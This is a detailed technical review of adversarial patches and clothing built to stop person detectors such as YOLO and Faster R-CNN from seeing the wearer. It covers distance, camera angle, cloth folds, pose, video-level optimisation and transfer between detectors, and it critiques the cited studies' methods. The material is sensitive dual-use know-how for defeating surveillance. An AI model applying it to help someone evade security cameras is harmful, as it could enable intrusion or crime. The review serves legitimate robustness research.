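A camera's software alters what the sensor measures by filling in missing colour values, removing noise, and correcting the white balance and contrast. Noise removal can smooth away fine parts of a pattern, and colour correction can change the colours of what remains. Testers can measure the effect of this processing alone by photographing the same scene with several cameras.

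In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed adversarial patches with two cameras and four smartphones. One person held a patch and another stood nearby without one. YOLOv5 consistently detected the person without a patch in pictures from all six devices. The patch of Thys and colleagues had an attack success rate of 35% on the Canon, 20% on the Sony, Huawei and Samsung, 10% on the Redmi and 0% on the iPhone. A new patch, which Wei, Wang and colleagues computed using simulated camera processing, had a success rate between 90% and 100% on all six.

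Each percentage rests on 20 pictures, five from each of four sessions. The difference between 10% and 20% is only two pictures, which means little. The difference between seven successes on the Canon and none on the iPhone is harder to attribute to chance, though pictures from the same session resemble each other. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) gives stronger evidence that the camera can determine whether an attack works. It describes attacks designed to deceive an image classifier behind one camera's lens or processing, but not the same classifier behind another camera, and more than 90% of them succeeded.

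Wei and colleagues describe camera processing as inherently weakening attacks, but their own digital results are less clear. When they applied four simulated processing settings to the test photographs, the attack success rate of the patch by Thys and colleagues rose from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. The rate for random noise also rose, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%, so the processing made people harder to detect in general. But the patch's advantage over noise grew too, from 12 percentage points to between 14 and 23. Processing can evidently strengthen a pattern as well as weaken it.

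Their new patch even did better in physical tests than in digital ones, with an average attack success rate of 95.8% against 54.4%. The two tests used different photographs, but the scoring probably explains much of the gap. In the digital test, any box with a confidence score above 0.001 could count as a detection, while the physical test appears to have used a threshold of about 0.25.

Testers can easily isolate the effect of compression by saving the same recording at several quality levels and running the detector on each. Wei and colleagues tried JPEG compression as a defence on their photographs. It reduced the new patch's ASR only from 95.8% to 93.3% and raised the ASR of two simpler versions from about 70% to about 90%, so it is not a reliable defence. Surveillance cameras normally send compressed video, which can lose much more detail when the connection is slow, and the JPEG test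 is weak evidence of how the patches would perform under those conditions.

### Why fine detail vanishes with distance

The further away a garment is, the fewer pixels it occupies. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, printed a pattern of 200 × 133 coloured squares on paper measuring 72 × 50 centimetres, so each square was about 3.6 millimetres high. Suppose a camera's view is as wide as the distance to the subject, for example 10 metres wide at 10 metres, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If the software scales the frame to a width of 640 pixels, an object of height h at distance d has a height in pixels of

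640 × h / d

with both lengths in metres.

| Distance | Person 1.7 m tall | Print 0.72 m high | Rows of the pattern per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 272 pixels | 115 pixels | 1.7 |
| 10 m | 109 pixels | 46 pixels | 4.3 |
| 20 m | 54 pixels | 23 pixels | 8.7 |
| 40 m | 27 pixels | 12 pixels | 17.4 |

At 40 metres, the print, which had 26,600 squares in the file, occupies about 12 × 8 pixels, so each pixel mixes the colours of nearly 300 squares. If half of those squares are black and half white, the pixel is grey however they are arranged. Alternating stripes must each be at least one pixel wide to remain visible, which at this distance means more than 6 centimetres.

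A longer lens or a larger frame size at detection preserves more of the pattern's detail. Doubling the focal length or the frame size makes a print at 20 metres look roughly as it did at 10. A camera with more pixels doesn't help if the software shrinks every frame to 640 pixels before detection. Distances in metres are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different cameras, and the wearer's height in pixels would be a better measure.

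Distance also changes the image in ways that simple shrinking does not reproduce. Cheng and colleagues describe the effect of air with the equation

I(d) = I₀ · e^(−βd) + S · (1 − e^(−βd))

Here I₀ is the print's colour close up, S is the colour of the sky near the horizon, and β is larger in hazy air. As d grows, every colour moves towards S, so contrast shrinks. Next, a filter in front of the sensor blurs the light slightly to prevent false patterns, and each sensor element averages the light that falls on it. This blur stays the same size on the sensor as the wearer's image shrinks, so it covers more of the garment. Finally, the camera's software sharpens the picture and adjusts its colours.

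To test this account, the team photographed printed images at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres and compared the photographs with simulated ones. With simple shrinking, the average error grew from about 0.11 to 0.16 as distance increased, whereas the full simulation's error stayed near 0.11. Removing the software adjustments from the full simulation, then the blur, and then the effects of the air raised its average error to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 in turn, so all three contribute.

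Much of the attack's loss at long range came from computing the pattern for images unlike those a camera produces. A patch computed with simple shrinking had an average ASR of 22% between 3.5 and 41 metres. Adding the realistic simulation raised this to 65%, and changing how the team balanced near and far distances raised it further to 74%.

### How far the effect reaches

Cheng and colleagues tested their improved patch on YOLOv5, the detector they had computed it for, at eight further distances. Three people carried it in three places. The team also photographed people without a patch.

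| Distance | ASR with patch | ASR without patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 39 points |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 41 points |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 98 points |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 93 points |
| 28 m | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| 38 m | 73% | 2% | 71 points |
| 45 m | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| 50 m | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| *Average* | *76%* | *16%* | *60 points* |

The 100% at 50 metres is almost meaningless, because YOLOv5 missed nearly everyone at that distance even without the patch. Subtracting the control results lowers the average from 76% to 60 percentage points. The patch was also much less effective at 5 and 9 metres than at 15 to 28, so it would work less well as a wearer walking towards the camera got close. The researchers explain that only coarse shapes remain visible from far away, and the coarse shapes that work there can conflict with those that work close up.

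The same team made clothes with this method. Seen from the front and back, the clothes evaded detection 76% of the time on average, compared with 37% for clothes based on the repeating print from *Adversarial Texture* and close to zero for plain clothes. But their success rate fell to 38% when any overlapping box counted as a detection, because YOLOv5 had drawn small boxes around human-like shapes in the print. An intruder alarm would respond to those boxes too. The patch worked about equally well when filmed with other phones, averaging 74% on the Xiaomi used for the main tests, 68% on a Huawei and 72% on an Oppo.

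Most other tests cover shorter distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports stronger effects at "moderate" distances of 1 to 1.5 metres. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier physical experiments took place at 4 metres. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports successful attacks from 2.5 to 20 metres, but describes some earlier methods as effective only at about 3 to 6 metres and within 30 degrees of the front. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a printed patch lost much of its effect as the distance increased to 9 metres, with a detector's AP on photographs of the patch rising from 60% to 85%.

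In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several patterns at different distances in simulation. The attack success rate (ASR) of their own camouflage fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Over the same range, random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because small figures are harder to detect whatever they wear. The computed pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 points to 29, a larger drop than the 35-point fall in its ASR. The camouflage of Hu and colleagues scored 65.2% at 3 metres but 29.1% at 9 metres, slightly below the random pattern.

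The decline is sometimes uneven. Bagley and colleagues filmed their cut-outs from 2 to 9 metres away and found that the patches generally weakened with distance, but with large jumps at some distances. They suspect that losses in the camera and the ambient light are responsible. A test at one or two distances can easily hit one of these jumps, and its result would then be a poor guide to other distances.

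### Angle and partial covering

When a flat print turns away from the camera, its visible width shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to 77% at 40 degrees and half at 60 degrees. Testers can isolate this effect by turning the wearer in fixed steps at a constant distance. Bagley and colleagues did this with their cut-outs, turning them up to 45 degrees to either side. The patches' effect roughly declined as the angle increased, though some still worked at the extremes. With real people, shifting or tilting the patch made it fail in most cases. Clothing with a pattern all round avoids part of the problem, but Zhang and colleagues still found side views the weakest, probably because the body's side shows less of the pattern.

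Camera height also matters. A camera mounted 4 metres up sees the chest of someone 5 metres away from about 28 degrees above, but testers often film from eye level. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, raising the viewpoint from 5 to 30 degrees lowered the ASR of their own pattern from 98.8% to 88.9%. The ASR of Hu and colleagues' camouflage fell from 47.0% to 15.1%, about the same as random camouflage at that angle.

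A bag, a crossed arm or another pedestrian can hide part of the pattern, which removes some of the features that lower the detector's score. These obstructions can also make the person harder to detect, and so make the garment seem more effective than it is. Testers should therefore film a control garment with the same bag or crossed arms.

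## How have failed trials been used to improve the patterns?

A failed trial helps designers if they can tell why the garment failed. To find out, they film someone wearing the garment, run the detector on the video and pick out the frames in which it detected the wearer. If many of these frames share a condition, such as a crease across the chest or a side view, the designers add it to their simulation. They then compute a new pattern, print it and repeat the test.

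Researchers usually describe the garment that worked and leave out their earlier attempts. But many studies start from a known weakness in an earlier garment, often another team's. Some teams also print two versions of their own garment, one with the correction and one without, and film both. This shows the effect of the correction more clearly than a comparison with an older pattern, which usually differs from the new one in several ways.

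### Expectation over transformation

Designers add conditions to the simulation through a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it after other researchers had found that adversarial images often stop working when the viewpoint changes slightly. Instead of optimising a pattern for one view, the program optimises its average result over many random changes. For a garment, it looks for the pattern δ that minimises

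E[f(t(δ))], with t drawn at random from T

Here t is one change to the pattern's appearance, such as a rotation, a shadow or a crease, and T is the range of possible changes with their probabilities. f is the detector's score for the wearer, and E is the average. The program can't try every possible change, so it draws a new sample in each round and computes the gradient for it. The random rotations and brightness changes that Thys and colleagues applied to their patch are a simple case.

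Suppose the wearer's detection score with pattern A is 0.1 on flat cloth and 0.8 on creased cloth, while with pattern B it is 0.3 and 0.4. If T contains only flat cloth, the program selects A. If half of the draws from T are creased, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.35, so the program selects B. At a detection threshold of 0.5, B hides the wearer in both conditions, while A does so only on flat cloth. Correcting T can therefore make a pattern weaker on flat cloth in a digital test and still improve the real garment.

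Athalye and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it "rifle", and photographed it from many viewpoints. The classifier chose "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and a type of turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100. The printer's colours had varied from one print to the next, so the team included random colour errors in T.

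The simulated conditions used to design a pattern are always an approximation, because nobody can capture the true range of conditions without modelling every physical effect. Designers can't simply add more conditions without a drawback, since the more kinds of change an object had to withstand, the more its surface generally had to differ from the original. A failed trial helps them see which missing condition is worth adding despite that larger difference.

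### Folds

The 2019 patch was carried on a stiff board. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* tested a patch of this kind printed on a T-shirt, and YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames. The paper attributes much of the failure to wrinkles, which change constantly as someone walks. Rotating, scaling or tilting a flat image in software does not reproduce them.

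The team measured the wrinkles by filming people in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. A program located up to 128 corners of the board in each frame and matched them with the same corners in another frame. This gave the distance and direction in which each point of the cloth had moved. To work out how the cloth between the corners had moved, the researchers used a thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending:

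Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

Δ(p) is the displacement of a point p with coordinates φ and ψ, and the formula is applied once for horizontal and once for vertical movement. The three terms that contain a coefficient a can shift, stretch or slant the whole print, while the sum bends it locally around the checkerboard corners p̂ᵢ. A program chose a and c so that the corners ended up where the camera had recorded them. It could then bend any candidate pattern the way the real T-shirt had bent, and it drew these deformations at random as part of T.

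Xu and colleagues also printed a colour chart on a T-shirt, photographed it, and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour will look on cloth. To separate the effect of modelling folds from the other improvements, they printed a third T-shirt using the new method without the fold model.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
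|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The best T-shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 was 39 percentage points higher than the 2019 method's, but the fold model accounts for only 20 of those points, and the rest of the new method accounts for the other 19. The comparison is otherwise fair, since the team recomputed the 2019 method's patch at the same size and on the same checkerboard videos.

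The physical test used videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial T-shirt. Against YOLOv2, the success rate was 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% in places and on people that had not appeared in the checkerboard videos. The last figure is good evidence that the pattern works beyond the original people and rooms. The digital test was less independent because its 10 videos, which had not been used to compute the pattern, came from the same five scenes as the 30 that had.

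### A setting chosen on cloth

The team's program minimised the detector's average score plus λ·g(δ), where g is the total variation, a measure of the pattern's roughness. The weight λ therefore controls smoothness, and a larger value gives a smoother print. Xu and colleagues tried three values against YOLOv2:

| λ | Digital ASR | Physical ASR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% | 31 points |
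| 3 | 74% | 57% | 17 points |
| 5 | 69% | 55% | 14 points |

Of the three values tested, λ = 1 did best digitally but worst on cloth. The researchers suggest that a real camera may not capture the sharp details of the λ = 1 pattern well. They chose λ = 3, which did 8 points worse than λ = 1 on the screen but 6 points better on the T-shirt.

The result for λ = 3 is the same 57% that the team reports as its main physical result, so the team probably used the same videos to choose the setting and to score it. This tends to inflate the result, because the design that scores highest usually owes part of its lead to luck. If three designs were equally effective and each measurement had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 4 points too high on average. Here the effect is probably small compared with the 20 points from the fold model, but the two-point difference between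 λ = 3 and λ = 5 is too small to show that 3 is better. A separate set of videos, filmed after the choice, would have given an unbiased score.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines this weight in detail because it visibly affects a patch's structure and performance.

### Side views

The T-shirt's success rate fell sharply once the wearer turned 30 degrees away from the camera. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* calls this the segment-missing problem. Because the patch wraps around the body, a camera at the side records only a strip of it, but the program had optimised the patch as a whole.

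Covering the garment with copies of the patch is only a partial remedy, because the camera then records pieces of several neighbouring copies. The team measured this by pasting patterns onto people in the Inria photographs and computing YOLOv2's average precision (AP). AP was 35.2% with the complete 2019 patch but 82.7% with random cut-outs from a sheet of repeated copies, not far below the 96.3% for random colours.

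The researchers therefore required every cut-out to work by itself. They trained a neural network to generate textures, using only layers that apply the same operation at every position, so that no part of the texture mattered more than another. They then optimised a small block whose opposite edges join up. In each round, the program took a random piece of the block, often across a join, and adjusted the block to make that piece more effective. Random cut-outs from the finished texture lowered AP to 36.2%, almost as far as the complete 2019 patch did. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, since the network by itself lowered AP to 47.0% and the wrap-around block by itself to 66.4%.

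In the physical test, three people turned in front of a camera in two places. The attack success rate against YOLOv2, averaged over nine detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothing in random colours. The print worked almost every time from the front and back but was weaker from the side, where the camera sees less cloth, so the repeating texture reduced the problem with viewing angle without removing it.

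The team also computed a separate print for each of three other detectors, with average success rates of 70% for YOLOv3, 93% for Faster R-CNN and 86% for Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector. But the researchers halved the size of the images before passing them to YOLOv3, so the 70% does not apply to full-size frames.

### From a repeating print to a modelled body

The 2022 test counted a detection only if the box overlapped the person by an IoU of at least 0.5. A year later, Hu and colleagues, a group that included most of the same researchers, tested the repeating print again with lower limits. In a digital test on Faster R-CNN, the print's success rate fell from 99.98% at an IoU limit of 0.5 to 1.44% at 0.01, a steeper drop than Yan and colleagues later measured. The 93% success rate against Faster R-CNN in the 2022 physical test also used the 0.5 limit, so it probably counts many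 badly placed boxes as missed detections.

The group's next pattern, a digital camouflage, scored between 95% and 99.5% over the same range of limits. They computed it on a three-dimensional model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, so the program could render the clothes from any side. The program also automated part of the cycle of testing and revision by sampling a viewing angle more often if the detector still found the figure from that angle.

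Clothes on a computer model fit perfectly, but real clothes slip and stretch. This is hard to simulate because a shirt is sewn from flat pieces, so two points that touch at a seam may be far apart on the printed sheet. When the researchers stretched the sheet slightly in software, patches of background appeared on the front of the shirt and pieces of its back appeared on the sleeves. They fixed this by making a second map of the shirt with the pieces joined at the seams, moving the pattern on that map, and transferring the result back to the flat pieces. They also bent the three-dimensional figure at random.

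Three actors then wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle 3 metres from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors. The team tested Faster R-CNN on 192 frames per outfit, with a detection threshold of 0.5 and an IoU threshold of 0.1.

| Clothing | Frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0 of 192 | 0% |
| Computed without deformation | 37 of 192 | 19.27% |
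| Computed with deformation | 165 of 192 | 85.94% |

This is strong evidence that the team had found the right cause. The last two outfits differed in whether the program had simulated moving cloth, and their results were 67 points apart. That gap is much larger than chance could plausibly produce, even if frames from the same video are very similar. The results were nearly identical indoors and outdoors.

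The 86% is lower than the 93% for the repeating print, but the 2023 test was harder because the camera was a metre further away and even a loose box around the wearer counted as a detection. The background images used in the computation were separate from those used in the digital test, and the physical videos were new. As in 2022, there were only three wearers and two places, and the wearers only turned on the spot.

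### Free movement

People also sit, crouch and lift their arms, and Xu and colleagues had already found that such changes in pose matter. In a test with five new people 1 to 2 metres from the camera, their T-shirt had a success rate of 63% on someone running on the spot, 53% on someone crouching and 32% on someone sitting. The fold model had raised the rate for crouching from 27% to 53%, but added only 6 points for sitting, because a wrinkled T-shirt on an upright body is a poor approximation of one on a seated body.

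In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) added body pose to the random changes. They filmed a person and trained a neural network to draw them in new poses and from new angles. For each pixel, the network outputs which point of the body surface is visible there, so the program can replace the clothing's texture without rebuilding the figure. This takes less than half a second per image, compared with 15 minutes to 5 hours for the other methods they tried. In each round, the program picked random poses from a statistical model fitted to the filmed person's movements and a public collection of human poses.

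In a digital test with 1,000 random poses, the new clothing scored 85.8% against Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.1, while the 2023 camouflage scored 25.5%. When Li and colleagues held the pose fixed during the computation, their own method scored 25.4%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from varying the pose rather than from the new way of drawing the pattern.

The test somewhat favoured the new method because the test poses, though new, came from the same statistical model as the poses in the computation. The researchers also tried five recorded movement sequences that the program had not used. The average success rate was 79%, which is better evidence that the clothing can work during unfamiliar movement.

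Li and colleagues report physical success rates of 85% for their clothing and 25% for the 2023 camouflage. The 85% fits their other physical results, but they describe no physical test of the camouflage. The 25% is close to the camouflage's score in the digital test, which used their recreation of the pattern on their own body model. It is therefore unclear whether the two outfits were filmed under the same conditions.

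For the physical tests, the team printed long-sleeved tops and trousers. In one-minute phone videos filmed in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library, the success rates against Faster R-CNN were 84%, 83% and 80%. Another series, with 100 frames from each of six scenes and distances of 1 to 5 metres, had success rates of 92% to 98%. The rates varied more between the two series than between places within either one, so movements or distances may matter more than the setting.

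The clothing's effect also depended partly on who wore it. The researchers filmed five people to build the body models for their physical tests. When they computed a pattern on one person and tested it on another, the success rate fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in build and movement. The clothes may therefore work less well on a stranger than they did in the physical tests. Covering more of the body also raised the score in a digital test, from 23% with a pattern on the torso alone to 47% with the arms added and 84% with the thighs as well.

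### Continuous video

All of these methods minimise an average over separate images. A pattern can have a good average and still fail for a few frames in every walk, which may be enough to set off an alarm. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised whole walking sequences instead, and gave the worst frames more weight. If L(xₜ) is the detector's score for the wearer in frame t, that frame's weight is

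wₜ = exp(γL(xₜ)) / Σₖ exp(γL(xₖ))

The researchers set γ to 2. In a sequence of two frames with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first then gets 83% of the weight and the second 17%, so the program works mainly on the frames where the wearer is most visible to the detector.

The team computed adversarial patterns for a shirt, trousers and a hat to use against YOLOv3. A neural network simulated how the cloth would hang and swing, for fabrics ranging from light and soft to heavy and stiff. The team then printed the full outfit and three reduced versions, and filmed 48 videos of each, half indoors and half outdoors, lasting about three seconds apiece. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high and angled steeply down at the wearer. The detection threshold was 0.3, which is lower than in most tests and makes detection harder to evade.

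| Outfit | Frames without a detection | Videos without any detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 86.2% | 19 of 48 |
| No hat | 61.7% | 6 of 48 |
| No extra weight for the worst frames | 71.3% | 2 of 48 |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 1 of 48 |

Giving more weight to the worst frames raised the success rate per frame by 15 percentage points. The effect on whole videos was much greater, with the wearer going completely undetected in 19 videos instead of 2. Counting only frames would have hidden most of this improvement. The table also confirms that misses cluster, because almost no video would have passed without a detection if frames were independent. Even so, YOLOv3 detected the wearer of the full outfit at least once in 60% of the videos.

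The steep camera angle makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. In the digital tests, the success rates of all four older attacks rose as the camera moved higher. The 2023 camouflage, for example, went from 21% at 40 degrees above horizontal to 58% at 70 degrees. YOLOv3 probably has difficulty detecting people seen from above, whatever they wear. The results include no ordinary clothing for comparison, so some of the 86.2% may be due to the camera position. The comparisons between the four outfits are more reliable because all four outfits were filmed using the same plan.

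The hat's large contribution may also depend on this angle, because the head and shoulders take up much of the visible figure from steeply above. A camera at eye level would capture far more of the shirt. Zhou and colleagues describe the camera positions in detail but do not report the number of wearers, so it is unclear how far the results depend on one person's build or walk.

### All-round camouflage from tiles

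In *AdvTiles*, Wang and colleagues returned to the weakness at certain viewing angles. They argue that the 2023 camouflage is hard to correct locally because its colour regions depend on a limited number of control points. Their program instead builds the clothing from 76 small camouflage tiles, adjusting the shapes within each tile and choosing where each one goes while keeping the edges of neighbouring tiles compatible.

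The researchers rendered a digital person against 912 street backgrounds, each in four versions for sunny, rainy, dusk and night conditions. They used 2,432 of these images to compute the pattern and 1,216 to test it. They did not rule out that versions of the same street appeared in both sets, which would make the test less independent. Both sets also showed the same digital person. The researchers chose the size and number of tiles by their success rates, but did not name a separate set of images for that choice.

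Against YOLOv5, the tile camouflage had a success rate of 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for the 2023 camouflage and 12.8% for a random one. When repeated over all of the clothing, the 2022 print scored 96.9% and AdvReal, a more recent patch, scored 97.2%. The tiles therefore hardly improved on the strongest earlier result in this test, but their pattern was less conspicuous.

The success rate was above 95% from all six horizontal directions the team tested, but the pattern's own contribution varied more. Random camouflage succeeded 24.0% of the time from the front and 49.3% from one side, where a person is narrower and harder to detect. Subtracting these values leaves an advantage of 74 percentage points from the front and 47 from that side, so the side view remains the weak point, although this isn't visible in the raw success rate.

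For the physical test, people wearing the tile camouflage, the 2023 camouflage and ordinary camouflage appeared together in the same indoor and outdoor scenes. This is a good design because the light and camera were the same for all three. The tile camouflage scored above 90% at most angles around the body. The 2023 camouflage varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The detector evidently detected people easily in these scenes, so most of the 90% is due to the pattern. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of wearers or frames in the main text, so the margin of error is unknown.

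### Harder tests or different tests?

Each new study reports a large improvement over earlier clothing, but it also changes the test. The 2023 camouflage has been through several digital tests, with very different results:

| Test of the 2023 camouflage | Detector | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: standing figure seen from all sides | Faster R-CNN | 99.4% |
| Li and colleagues: fixed pose | Faster R-CNN | 97.2% |
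| Li and colleagues: varied poses | Faster R-CNN | 25.5% |
| Hu and colleagues: standing figure seen from all sides | YOLOv3 | 94.5% |
| Li and colleagues: varied poses | YOLOv3 | 23.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues: walking figure seen from above | YOLOv3 | 40.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: varied distance, angle and weather | YOLOv5 | 73.6% |

Part of this drop shows a real limit, because people do move and surveillance cameras often hang above head height. But each newer pattern was tested in conditions that favored it. Zhou and colleagues designed and tested their outfit for cameras 40 to 70 degrees above horizontal, whereas Hu and colleagues had designed theirs for cameras near eye level. In the overhead test, the repeating print of 2022 scored 80.7%, twice the score of the 2023 camouflage that had replaced it, so neither of these two patterns is simply better.

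To find out whether a new pattern is better in general, testers have to try both it and the old pattern under the old conditions as well as the new ones. Li and colleagues did this for pose. With a fixed pose, their clothing scored 98.4% against Faster R-CNN, and the 2023 camouflage scored 97.2%. With varied poses, the scores were 85.8% and 25.5%, so their pattern gained about 60 points without doing worse in the fixed pose. Zhou and colleagues published no such comparison at eye level, so their outfit, which does better from above, may do worse from the front.

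## Does a pattern made for one detector fool another?

A garment can fool an unknown detector only if its pattern transfers, meaning that a pattern made for one detector also works against another. Published transfer rates range from about 0.1% to over 95%, and nearly all come from digital tests.

### Why patterns transfer

Most detectors in garment tests were trained to recognize people using the same COCO photographs, so they probably rely on many of the same visual features. A pattern that disrupts those features can lower the scores of a detector that wasn't used to design it.

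Wu and colleagues retrained several detectors from scratch, with the same designs but different weights, to test whether a pattern depends on the exact weights of one network. Their YOLOv2 pattern had lowered average precision (AP) to 10.7% on the original YOLOv2. On the retrained one, it lowered AP to 7.5%, compared with 47.1% for a grey patch, so its effect evidently does not depend on the weights from one training run. The same pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP to 18.1%, almost as far as the 17.8% from a pattern computed against YOLOv3.

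Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. A pattern computed against one version of Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv3's AP to 57.6%, only 8 points below its AP with the grey patch. Shared training data can't fully explain transfer either, because patterns computed with COCO-trained detectors also worked on detectors trained on Pascal VOC, another public image collection.

These were digital results. On the team's printed sweatshirts, the YOLOv2 designs did not transfer well to other detectors.

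### Why they often fail

Detectors with different designs may combine the same features in different ways. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed patterns for cameras mounted high above a street and tried them on other detectors in simulation. A pattern made for YOLOv5 had an attack success rate of 87% on YOLOv2, but patterns made for YOLO detectors reached only 4% to 30% on Faster R-CNN. The team also tested Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image. The pattern made for Deformable DETR reached about 74% on YOLO detectors, while YOLO patterns reached between 16% and 62% on Deformable DETR.

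In another test in the same study, a pattern made for YOLOv2 had an ASR of 77% on Faster R-CNN, far above that 30% ceiling. The researchers do not explain the difference, so their exact transfer rates warrant some caution.

Input size can also matter because it affects how much of a print's detail survives, but a mismatch in size does not always weaken the pattern. Wu and colleagues computed patterns for Faster R-CNN on images whose shorter side was 250 pixels, tested them at 800, and found that the lower resolution produced stronger patterns.

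Developers release each YOLO version in several sizes, so a test on "YOLOv9" could have very different results depending on the size used. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes camouflage computed against one size of YOLOv10 and rendered onto the clothes of synthetic people. Compared with random camouflage in the same colours, it lowered AP, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.50 on the small YOLOv9s but only 0.18 on the large YOLOv9e.

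Smaller models were not always more vulnerable. The smallest YOLOv12 lost 0.27 AP, less than some larger models. The researchers point out that the smallest models started about 20 points lower than the largest even with random camouflage, so they had less AP to lose.

How well a pattern transfers also depends on the detector used to compute it. Bayer and colleagues tested 280 patches on 28 real-time detectors and found that patches computed on larger models generally transferred better. YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were the hardest to fool, and patches computed on their larger models transferred best.

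### Newer YOLO versions and transformers

Patterns from 2019 and 2022 seem to do little against recent YOLO versions. Huang and colleagues took pattern files that other teams had released for YOLOv2 and rendered them onto people seen from above. Against YOLOv2, these patterns still had attack success rates of 40% to 53%, compared with 13% to 17% for plain or random patches. The team then measured recall, the share of people detected, on the smallest models of three newer YOLO versions.

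| Pattern computed against YOLOv2 | Recall, YOLOv8n | Recall, YOLOv10n | Recall, YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried patch (2019) | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial T-shirt (2019) | 95.6% | 92.8% | 97.1% |
| Repeating print (2022) | 97.0% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| AdvReal, the team's earlier patch | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

The same files worked on YOLOv2, so damaged or badly recomputed patterns can't explain the high recall. The newest pattern transferred much better to YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n but hardly affected YOLOv12n. The study gives no recall for plain clothing on these three detectors, so the patterns may not have caused all of the misses.

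YOLOv12n resisted, but other newer versions may still be vulnerable. In a digital test by Wang and colleagues, their tile camouflage, computed against YOLOv8, had an ASR of 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26, the latest generation from Ultralytics. They don't report how random camouflage did on YOLO26.

Li and colleagues, whose UV-Attack clothing did well in varied poses, highlight a black-box attack success rate (ASR) of 49.5% on YOLOv8. They computed the pattern against Faster R-CNN and tested it digitally, with the person's pose fixed in both steps. The 2023 camouflage of Hu and colleagues scored 25.3% under the same conditions. When Li's team computed its pattern against YOLOv3 instead, the ASR on YOLOv8 rose to 58.6%. None of these figures measures how well the clothing hides a moving person from YOLOv8.

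Using a transformer evidently does not make a detector immune to the Faster R-CNN pattern, which also scored 68% on Deformable DETR in that digital test. When people were filmed moving in the printed clothes, the pattern scored 65% on Deformable DETR and 82% on Faster R-CNN. In another digital test, with a motionless figure, the ASR was about 60% on ViTDet, which is also transformer-based, but relatively low on a version of Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors available at the time.

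### Computing one pattern against several detectors

A designer who doesn't know the target can optimise the pattern against several detectors and hope that it also works on others. The simplest way is to add up the detectors' scores and minimise the total. But even with a low total, one detector may still detect the wearer. Suppose the wearer scores 0.05 on YOLOv2 and 0.70 on Faster R-CNN with pattern A, and 0.40 on both with pattern B. A has the lower total, 0.75 against 0.80, but at a detection threshold of 0.5 only B hides the wearer from both detectors.

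A min-max objective would select B. It looks for the pattern δ that minimises the highest score:

max(L₁(δ), L₂(δ), …, Lₙ(δ))

Here Lᵢ is the wearer's score on detector i. In each round, the program adjusts the pattern against the detector that currently gives the wearer the highest score. If one detector is very hard to fool, the program can spend every round on it. The detectors' scores also have to be comparable, or the program will keep choosing a detector only because it gives higher numbers.

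Wu and colleagues computed patterns against several detectors at once by summing over them, with mixed results. The pattern computed against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together lowered YOLOv3's AP to 29.8%, but the pattern computed against YOLOv2 alone lowered it further, to 18.1%. On two photograph collections other than COCO, however, the patterns computed against several detectors were the most effective on Faster R-CNN.

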